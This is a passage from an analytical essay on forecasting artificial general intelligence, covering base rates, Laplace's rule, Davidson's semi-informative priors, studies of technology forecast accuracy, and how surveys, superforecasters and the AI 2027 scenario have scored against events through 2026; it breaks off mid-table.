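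The discount also applies only to claims we take on trust. Anyone can check METR's time horizons or the growth in computing power without accepting a forecaster's conclusion. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) found that expert judgment about AI timelines was generally poor and that models did better. This supports relying more on explicit extrapolations than on intuition, though extrapolation still involves judgment about which trend matters and how far to extend it.

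History doesn't provide a formula for correcting a date either. Simon's chess prediction took four times as long to come true as he had said, which made it 30 years late. If someone now expects AGI in 2030, adding 30 years gives 2060, but multiplying the four-year wait by four gives 2042. We can't tell which correction to use from one wave of mistaken forecasts by people who mostly knew one another.

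### Every wave thought it was different

Today's forecasters usually reply that this boom has much more substance than earlier ones. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a review for European policymakers by the Centre for Future Generations, finds inflated valuations and companies that use the AI label for show, but also substantial revenue and clearly demonstrated abilities. The table compares the three booms.

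| | 1956–1973 | 1980s | Current boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured progress | Separate demonstrations; little improvement in chess from 1956 to 1965, according to Dreyfus | More systems in use, each built by hand | Years of data on computing power, prediction error and time horizons |
| Money | About $16 million on machine translation in ten years | About $1 billion in 1985 | Over $252 billion of corporate investment in 2024, according to Senator |
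| Customers | Very few | Mostly large companies | 400 million weekly ChatGPT users by early 2025; OpenAI projected $3.7 billion of revenue for 2024, according to Centre for Future Generations |
| Grounds for forecasting human-level AI | Early success on simple problems | A few comparisons of computing power with the brain | Trends in computing power and measured ability, plus expert judgment |

The difference in money is more than eightyfold, even after inflation. But money and customers are weak evidence about AGI. Expert systems also had paying customers, and some saved them a lot of money, but they weren't a step toward general intelligence. Companies may also be having the same kind of trouble with generative AI that they had with earlier AI. Senator cites an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

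Every wave had reasons to think itself different. Simon could have pointed out that nobody before him had a machine that proved theorems. A fairer test is whether today's methods have fixed the problems critics found in the old ones. They have largely fixed two. Language models learn from text, so nobody has to write their knowledge down rule by rule. They can also propose a few promising steps instead of searching through every possibility, which makes the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described much less of an obstacle. Reliability on unusual cases has improved but remains a problem, especially in jobs that need a 99% success rate.

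The trends also look different. When Dreyfus wrote, nine years of work on chess had produced almost no visible improvement, while METR's time horizons have grown from seconds to hours since 2019. If this were a repeat of the 1960s, progress should have stalled by now. This difference is the best reason to apply only a modest discount to forecasts based on these trends.

Bar-Hillel's warning still applies, though. Researchers in the 1950s mistook the easiest part of translation for most of it, and people today could be making the same mistake about software tasks whose answers a computer can check. A trend on those tasks can continue for years even if the difficult part of office work consists of other kinds of tasks.

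### Confident claims that machines couldn't

Skeptics have also made predictions that failed. *Chess and Computers*, a collection of historical material, includes an interview in which world champion Garry Kasparov declares "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" and asks whether his interviewer can imagine a machine writing a novel or poetry, or conducting the interview. IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997, and language models can now do all three of the other tasks, though the quality of their novels is debatable. As late as 1984, a panel of experts couldn't agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

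Lighthill did worse on particular abilities than on AGI. Handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach" to him, and he thought the prospects for commercially valuable machine translation were poor. Computers now do both routinely. But he reported, with evident sympathy, the view that expecting highly general learning systems in the 20th century was unrealistic, and that view was correct.

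Skeptics who set a deadline have sometimes been right. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won, though he would have lost a bet that none ever would. In these cases at least, people were better at judging that something wouldn't happen soon than that it couldn't happen at all. The incremental view's claim that AGI won't arrive by 2030 is therefore better supported than its claim that current methods can never produce it.

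These examples are all famous partly because they are striking, while few people now quote Shannon's sensible remarks from 1963. So we can't tell from a list of striking mistakes how often either side was wrong.

### A crash wouldn't settle the question

A collapse in AI share prices would not by itself show that the forecasts of AGI were hype, though many people will conclude that it does. Share prices reflect expected profits, and a company can build a better model and earn less from it. OpenAI's Dane Vahey has said that the price of using AI models fell by 99% in 18 months. Such a drop helps customers, but it could cause large losses for anyone who lent money on the assumption that prices would hold.

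*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026), a study of whether AI is in a financial bubble, argues that a valuable new technology and excessive valuations can easily coexist. One comparison is with telecom companies that borrowed heavily to lay more fiber-optic cable than they could use. Many investors lost their money, but the internet still changed the world economy.

A crash could still delay AGI by cutting off the money for chips and data centers. *Toward a new AI winter* (2026) models booms and busts and finds that both generally grow larger with each cycle. After the AI market collapsed in 1987, ordinary computers kept getting faster because other customers paid for them, and Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess only ten years later. Today AI companies buy many of the most advanced chips, so a collapse in their spending would do more damage.

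The model by Whitfill and colleagues roughly estimates that if a crash halved the growth in computing power, AI would reach a horizon of one working year around August 2030, instead of September 2028 at today's pace. A crash that severe would justify moving a forecast about two years later, but not abandoning it.

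## What base rates say about the chance of AGI

People who cite AI's history as a reason to expect a long wait often confuse two base rates. The first is how often dated predictions of human-level AI have come true, which so far is never. This helps us judge how much to trust the people who make such predictions. The second is how often researchers who set out to build an ambitious technology succeed in a given year. We need this rate to estimate when AGI will arrive, but the historical record behind it is much harder to interpret.

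### Ninety-five dated predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed the best-known collection of AGI forecasts. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which could be read as giving a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the prediction was a range.

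The predictions often differed by 50 years, but 34 of the 95 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This fits the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. A cynical explanation is that 20 years is soon enough to make the predictor's work sound important, but late enough that nobody will check the prediction during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether experts predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little sign of this, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

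AGI forecasts are likely to be poor whatever the forecasters' motives. People learn to judge accurately when they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody has had that feedback about AGI.

Armstrong and Sotala's most striking finding was that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, with 34% of the experts and 39% of the non-experts in the 16-to-25-year range. Katja Grace of AI Impacts explained in 2016 that this finding was a mistake. The spreadsheet recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, but not whether the person was an expert. One of the eight possible entries was "expert authority", and exactly 62 predictions had that label, the same as the number of experts in the paper. A journalist who had relied on experts could therefore count as an expert, while an AI researcher who had used a model counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good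 each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the predictors' actual fields.

| Predictor | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts no longer look alike. This doesn't establish that the experts knew more. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so AGI researchers might give early dates even if they had learned nothing about timing from their work.

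AI Impacts tried to measure such biases using the 65 predictions that remained after it removed duplicates and other doubtful entries. In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date among AGI researchers since 2000 was 2033, 18 years earlier than the median among other AI researchers. Surveys gave dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, probably because someone who expects AI in 2100 has little reason to announce it. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) therefore put the bias from voluntary statements at less than a decade, and the bias from asking especially optimistic groups at around two decades. Most of those predictions were for dates decades away, so adding 20 years to every AGI researcher's forecast of 2030 would be a mistake.

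### Why the failures say little about the date

By 2012, 15 of the 95 predicted dates had passed without human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala noticed that these failed predictions had allowed much the same lengths of time for AI to arrive as the whole collection had, and concluded that recent predictions might well contain the same errors.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a flaw in that reasoning. Suppose that for 30 years people have split their predictions evenly between 10, 20 and 30 years ahead. Most of the predictions that have already failed will be 10-year ones, because many of the longer ones haven't come due. If the failed predictions resemble the full set, recent predictors must be giving shorter waits than earlier ones did, so the two groups can't be making the same predictions.

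AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 gave very similar waits until AGI, although six from before 1980 were more optimistic. This is some evidence that predictors weren't responding to what happened in AI, but a sensible forecaster who gives AGI the same chance every year would also keep predicting the same wait.

A larger problem with counting failures is that, until AGI arrives, every predicted date that has passed is wrong by definition. Today's record would be zero successes whether AGI were going to arrive next year or in 2126, so it can't help us choose between the two. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, and a longer list of missed dates wouldn't fix it. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* gives 23 examples, 22 of them too early, but its compilers chose them because they had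 missed, so the list can't be used to calculate a success rate.

Past failed predictions justify giving less weight to anyone who bases a date on intuition or reputation. The evidence about the date itself is that researchers have worked on AI for decades without producing AGI, which would be equally informative if nobody had ever made a prediction.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to learn from a run of identical results. His example was the sunrise: if all you know is that the sun has risen every day so far, how sure should you be that it will rise tomorrow? For AGI, we can treat each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. Before the first trial, Laplace's method treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability of n failures in a row is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all those values:

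∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same calculation, the probability of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Once n years have failed, the chance that the next m years will fail too is the second probability divided by the first, or (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of success within those m years is whatever remains:

1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1)

If we count from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, the number of years without AGI, n, is 70 in 2026. The chance of AGI within the next ten years is then 10/81, or 12%. The median wait is n + 1 years, or 71 years, which gives a median arrival date of 2097.

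But someone could reasonably start counting in 2012, when deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's systems, began to dominate AI research. Then n is 14, the chance within ten years is 10/25, or 40%, and the median date is 2041. Starting with ChatGPT's release in 2022 would raise the ten-year chance to 67%.

These numbers differ because each start date depends on a judgment about what counts as trying. Starting in 1956 gives a year when a few dozen people worked on tiny computers the same weight as 2026. Starting in 2012 treats everything before deep learning as irrelevant, which will seem natural to supporters of the scaling view but not to supporters of the incremental view. Anyone who restarts the count after every breakthrough will always find that AGI is close. So we shouldn't quote either 12% or 40% as *the* base rate.

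Laplace's rule is also flawed in itself, because it ignores what we already know about how long things take. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* gives the example of someone who sees a building that has stood for a month and guesses that it will last about another month. The guess is silly because we know that buildings usually stand for many years. We also know that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, yet Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year after Dartmouth and a 91% chance within ten years.

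### Davidson's repair

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, kept the repeated trials but replaced the 50% with a more realistic figure. A prior is the probability we assign before looking at the specific evidence. His is "semi-informative" because it uses some general knowledge about how long research takes. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

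If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, the simplest version of his formula gives this chance of success within m more years, after n have failed:

m/(N + n + m − 1)

With N = 2, this is Laplace's rule. The formula gives even odds of success within the first N − 1 years. Davidson preferred N = 300 and thought anything from 100 to 1,000 was reasonable. The table applies the formula to the ten years from 2026.

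| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The start date now makes little difference. It mattered so much under Laplace's rule because the initial estimate is far too optimistic and only comes down after a long run of failures. If we expect a long wait from the beginning, an extra 56 years of failure is unsurprising and changes the estimate only slightly. But someone who counts from 2012 because they think deep learning is the right method should probably also raise the first-year chance. Raising it to 1/50 would give an estimate of 14%.

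The same arithmetic weakens the popular argument that AGI isn't near because researchers have failed to build it for 70 years. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, then 70 years of failure lower the chance for the next year only to 1/370. Davidson concluded in 2021 that the failures so far made it hard to justify a probability above about 15% for AGI by 2036, but couldn't by themselves justify one below 5%. To go much lower, a forecaster had to have other evidence or assume from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

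To choose the first-year chance, Davidson looked at four sets of comparable cases.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | About 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| Developments that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
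| Other major technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Davidson considered all four arguments fairly weak. For the most informative class, he listed 11 successful research efforts, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out efforts that failed, so it doesn't show that AGI is nearly due, even though AI research is now 70 years old. His cautious figure of 1/300 is partly meant to correct for this omission. The class of other technologies from 2020 is a check on the method. If the same reasoning applied to every ambitious project under way led us to expect many world-changing inventions in the next decade, the first-year chance would have to be too high.

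### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years measure research effort only crudely, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers had ever spent on AI. Research fields typically grow by about 4% a year, but the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11%. Trials were therefore accumulating more than twice as fast in AI as in a typical field, and his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%.

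In a third version, a trial was a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run. Davidson assumed that doubling total research effort had about the same effect as doubling computing power five times. He based this on image recognition, where total research effort roughly doubled over seven years while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result 44-fold, which is about five and a half halvings. He also put half the weight on versions that started counting trials only once AI projects had access to computing power comparable to the human brain's. His central estimate became 15%.

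| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The combined estimate also includes a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and it gives less weight to the versions under which AGI was most likely to have arrived already. The resulting probability of AGI by 2100 was 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%.

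One of his assumptions about computing power is out of date. In the slower of two scenarios, spending on the largest training run reached $100 million by 2036, while computing became 100 times cheaper. Scaling up from the figures he used for OpenAI's GPT-3, that implies a run of about 6.5 × 10²⁶ calculations. If training runs have grown fourfold a year since GPT-4, they passed that size in late 2025, more than a decade early. His faster scenario, in which spending reached $100 billion, now fits better. Without the brain comparisons, it gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 7% in the slower one. Repeating the exercise today would also mean counting the trials that have failed since 2020, which would lower the probability a little.

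A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong explanation of the framework, called the idea of a "first trial" "useless" because research has no clear-cut first attempt whose chance of success could determine the chances of all later ones. Davidson agrees that research isn't a series of independent attempts with a constant chance of success. He tried another model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so success is nearly impossible at first and becomes more likely later. When he gave this model and his original one the same chance of success in the first 100 years, their yearly chances were within a factor of two after about 50 years.

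That is a good defense of the formula, but it depends on not knowing how many steps remain. The probability should be lower than the formula gives if we know that three steps are left, and higher if we know that only one is. The scaling and incremental views disagree mostly about how many steps remain, which Davidson deliberately left out.

### How technology forecasts usually turn out

We can also look at how often people correctly predict when technologies in general will arrive. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) is the largest study of long-range forecasts. Mullins and her colleagues collected forecasts of at least ten years from 16 documents, including United Nations projections and NASA plans, and could check 435 of them. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the predicted wait. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for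 the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

By this test, 37% of the 128 technology forecasts succeeded. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is 14 years away, so by the same test it would succeed if full automation arrived between about 2036 and 2044. If his date is as reliable as a typical technology forecast, there is a 63% chance that full automation will miss that window or never happen. This is a reason to distrust narrow ranges, but not to move the date earlier or later, since Mullins found that long-range forecasts erred about equally in both directions.

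Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, and forecasts from expert judgment only 16%. This gives only weak support to the scaling view's methods, because the trend forecasts came from three documents with success rates from 20% to 68%, and nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study. The difference may have more to do with those few documents than with the methods.

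Forecasts about computing have a better record than those about most other fields. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel judge 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had in 1967 considered very likely by the end of the century. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, though they couldn't explain why from their data. They also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would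 happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when.

Other studies give different success rates. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in that period had come true or were on the way to doing so, and that specialists were no more accurate in their own fields than other people. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* reports an average accuracy of 0.76 for forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020, and again forecasts about information technologies were more accurate than those about physical ones. Part of this spread must come from scoring, because judges can disagree about whether a vague prediction came true.

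Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* is pessimistic about learning much from any of this. Its author, Luke Muehlhauser, had commissioned the Mullins study. One forecast in that study, from 1964, was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. This is hard to score, because a chess computer might count, or a machine that can pass IQ tests but do nothing else. The old forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so being right half the time could be excellent or terrible depending on how sure they were. And there is usually no simple method to compare their success rates with, so we can't tell whether a high rate reflects skill or just easy predictions, such as that the population will grow.

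The 80% for computing is therefore weak support for an AGI date. It is a reason to take forecasts of chips and training runs seriously. AGI depends on continued progress in both, but it may also need discoveries. Armstrong and Sotala argue that people are fairly good at predicting "grind", where progress comes from more work and money, and bad at predicting "insight", where someone has to have a new idea. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859 whose solution date nobody could sensibly forecast. A forecaster who extrapolates computing power to AGI has to argue that the rest is grind, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many had skipped that step.

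### Which past cases are comparable?

A forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing the reference class. If AGI belongs with computing technologies, forecasts of it deserve some trust. It could also belong with developments that transformed society, but Davidson could find only two good examples of these in the last 10,000 years, the rise of farming and the Industrial Revolution. His reviewers suggested other classes, such as hard business problems and the ancient dreams of immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply, and flying to the Moon, which was achieved in 1969.

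People who agree on a reference class can still get very different numbers from it. Two transformations in 10,000 years is a rate of 0.02% a year. But technology now advances far faster than in ancient times, so Davidson assumed that a transformation is more likely in years with more technological progress. This gave him an upper limit of 1/130, or about 0.8% a year, nearly 40 times the original rate. Of his four classes, mathematical conjectures have the best data but probably the least in common with AGI. The 1/170 estimate based on them may also be going out of date, since it reflects how quickly people solved such problems without today's AI.

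No choice of reference class is neutral, but some are worse than others. A class made up only of successes, or only of failures, can't give a rate. If forecasters choose a class after seeing the number it produces, the result only reflects what they already believed. Davidson uses several classes, some that give high probabilities and some that give low ones, which is better than relying on a favorite. The resulting estimates for AGI by 2036 run from 1% to 18%, a range wide enough to reflect the uncertainty.

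### When to set the base rate aside

Davidson described his estimate as what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and since then had heard only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI hadn't arrived. People reading about AI today can also consider what it does.

Specific evidence should override a base rate when it would look very different depending on whether the event is close or far away. Few buildings are torn down in any given year, but a demolition notice on the door is a good reason to ignore that statistic, while a neighbor's feeling that the building won't last is a poor reason. Many of the 95 predictions were like the neighbor's feeling. METR's time horizons are somewhere in between, because we would expect long horizons before AGI but don't know how far in advance they would appear.

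In 2021 Davidson thought that leaving out such evidence made his estimates for the next few years too high, because AI was then nowhere near AGI. In 2026 leaving it out probably makes them too low. AI can now often finish tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, which is much more likely if AGI is ten years away than if it is 200 years away, and Davidson put most of his probability on very long waits. The case for staying close to the base rate is stronger on questions where specific evidence is lacking, such as how many undiscovered obstacles remain.

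Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. Davidson's 15% already accounts for rapid growth in computing power, so raising it because data centers are getting bigger would count that growth again. They can still raise it for the capabilities the resulting models have shown, which his calculation ignored.

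## Whose forecasts of AI progress have been accurate?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but hundreds of shorter-term forecasts about AI have come due since 2016. Expert panels and superforecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, and have often underestimated its revenue. Company leaders who said AI would take over some kind of work by a certain date have mostly been too early. So people who expect AGI soon and people who expect it late can both point to results that seem to support them.

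### Right in 2016, wrong in 2022

The 352 researchers who answered AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, have the longest record. Katja Grace and her colleagues asked them when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school essay. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the results, gives two reasons to expect reasonable answers. The first is that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been very regular, even though individual breakthroughs were unpredictable. The second is that the average of many people's predictions is usually much better than one person's.

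In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the forecasts with events up to 2023. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six were late. The researchers had predicted that AI would write a good history essay in 2023, which Alexander graded as exactly right. Only one result fell outside their 90% confidence ranges. AI still couldn't beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds, which they had expected it to do by then.

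Grace repeated the questions in 2022, mostly with new people, and this time the forecasts were far too late. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast, and none came on time or late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming that early. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the researchers had thought were four to ten years away. The researchers also expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had reached that level in 2019.

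Alexander suspects that respondents choose a wait that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, regardless of the current year. Their predicted dates moved later by a median of three years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The dates would have moved six years if respondents had always given the same wait, and not at all if they had kept to fixed dates. Someone who always says "six years" about a milestone that arrives in 2023 will be off by one year in 2016 and by five years in 2022, despite having known no more the first time. So even a good result on 32 questions is weak evidence of skill when the answers all depend on one guess about the speed of AI progress.

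### Results that superforecasters thought unlikely

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) describes an early test of benchmark forecasts. In 2021, Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict the best scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. They expected the best MATH score to reach 12.7% by mid-2022, but it reached 50.3% because a model called Minerva had just raised the record from 7%.

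Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for mid-2023, and they held up well. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Metaculus users did about as well. Steinhardt had the impression that AI experts did badly when they gave opinions casually and much better when they wrote down numbers and could win a little money.

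The Forecasting Research Institute held the largest test of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

| What happened | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
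|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give the experts a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering 50%. The four failures aren't independent, because all four results depended on how quickly language models would improve, and anyone who underestimated that was likely to get every one wrong.

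The participants were far too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The group's median forecast was much better than a typical member's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. This supports extrapolating from trends, as the scaling view does, but only weakly, because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on those.

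Metaculus users have forecast AI better than chance, but not exceptionally well. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that they averaged a Brier score of 0.146 on the questions with known answers in a tournament that ran from December 2018 to December 2019. Alexander cites a later analysis of 1,373 of the site's yes-or-no questions, in which Metaculus forecasts were more accurate than Laplace's rule, but by a smaller margin on the 56 questions about AI than on the full set. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or the site may ask harder questions about it.

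### The forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of all 421 participants. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, which made them more optimistic about AI progress than almost any other group.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% after OpenAI announced o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
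| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts' solutions score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
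| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, was the furthest off, at 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasters' reasons and found that some hadn't extrapolated from existing scores, while others had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because they might attract scrutiny.

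Many people made the FrontierMath forecast after the score had jumped to 24%, so it is less impressive than it looks. Cotra registered her predictions about a week before that jump. She was too low on FrontierMath and too high on the other benchmarks, but came third overall. The survey is evidence against the view that forecasters always underestimate benchmarks. It suggests that people who already expected rapid progress in late 2024 had the speed about right for the following year.

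### Almost everyone was too slow for 2026

In August 2025, Benjamin Todd joined the LEAP panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI progressed faster than he predicted, reaching 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest participants had expected 40% by the end of 2025, a year before Todd expected 32%, even though he had seen several more months of progress.

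The LEAP panel made a similar mistake on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted a best score of 14% in 2026, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than it looked, but the panel was asked to predict the best score, and its forecast was clearly too low. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025.

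The panel's forecast of the 80% time horizon was also too low, since AI had nearly reached the year-end figure while the survey was still open. Todd had predicted about six hours by the end of 2026, roughly double the panel's median. He blames his slow forecasts partly on caution. The faster progress that began in 2024 continued, but in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would, so he often chose a number halfway between the old rate and the new one.

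Forecasters were furthest off on mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054, almost 30 years away. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had used as an example of a problem that needs insight.

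Other groups did only slightly better on this question. In LEAP's second wave, in August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). They gave it 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to AIGazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. The first solution came about a year later. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

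Cotra made the same kind of error when she forecast that AI probably still wouldn't be able to write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal by the end of 2026. This was one of five things she listed that AI probably wouldn't be able to do by then, and she had expected to be wrong about one in five.

These results count against one claim of the incremental view, that systems trained on existing text can't produce important new ideas. They are weaker evidence against its other arguments, because mathematics is unusually easy for a computer to check.

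### How close *AI 2027* has come

A scenario is harder to score than a list of probabilities. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, score it by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story. They estimate that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but the figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while counting each of the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule.

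The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The scenario also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead, but the real gap between the top American companies was two months at most. The largest shortfall was in how much AI speeds up AI research. By the end of 2025, the speedup was only about as large as its authors had originally believed it was at the start of the story.

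The score for time horizons depends heavily on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the published graph, which contained an error. Readers in April 2025 saw the graph, so the lower score seems fairer to them.

By August 2026 the authors put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, meaning that events that take a year in the scenario take 13 to 17 months in reality. Faster progress doesn't explain all of the rise from 65%, because they had dropped some of the older predictions. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts anyone made, and points out that it even underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

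This is an impressive record for such a detailed story. However, the events that made *AI 2027* famous, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent, are set in 2027, so the scores don't cover them. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027, and that prediction hasn't been scored either. A scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026), rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, rates the prediction that openly available models would fade as clearly wrong, and leaves the other four undecided.

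### Company leaders and skeptics

The best-known predictions come from individuals. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that tracks the most publicized ones. By September 2026, it had resolved five and counted one as correct. The table includes these five and three others.

| Who | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, so people should stop training radiologists | Wrong about the need for radiologists |
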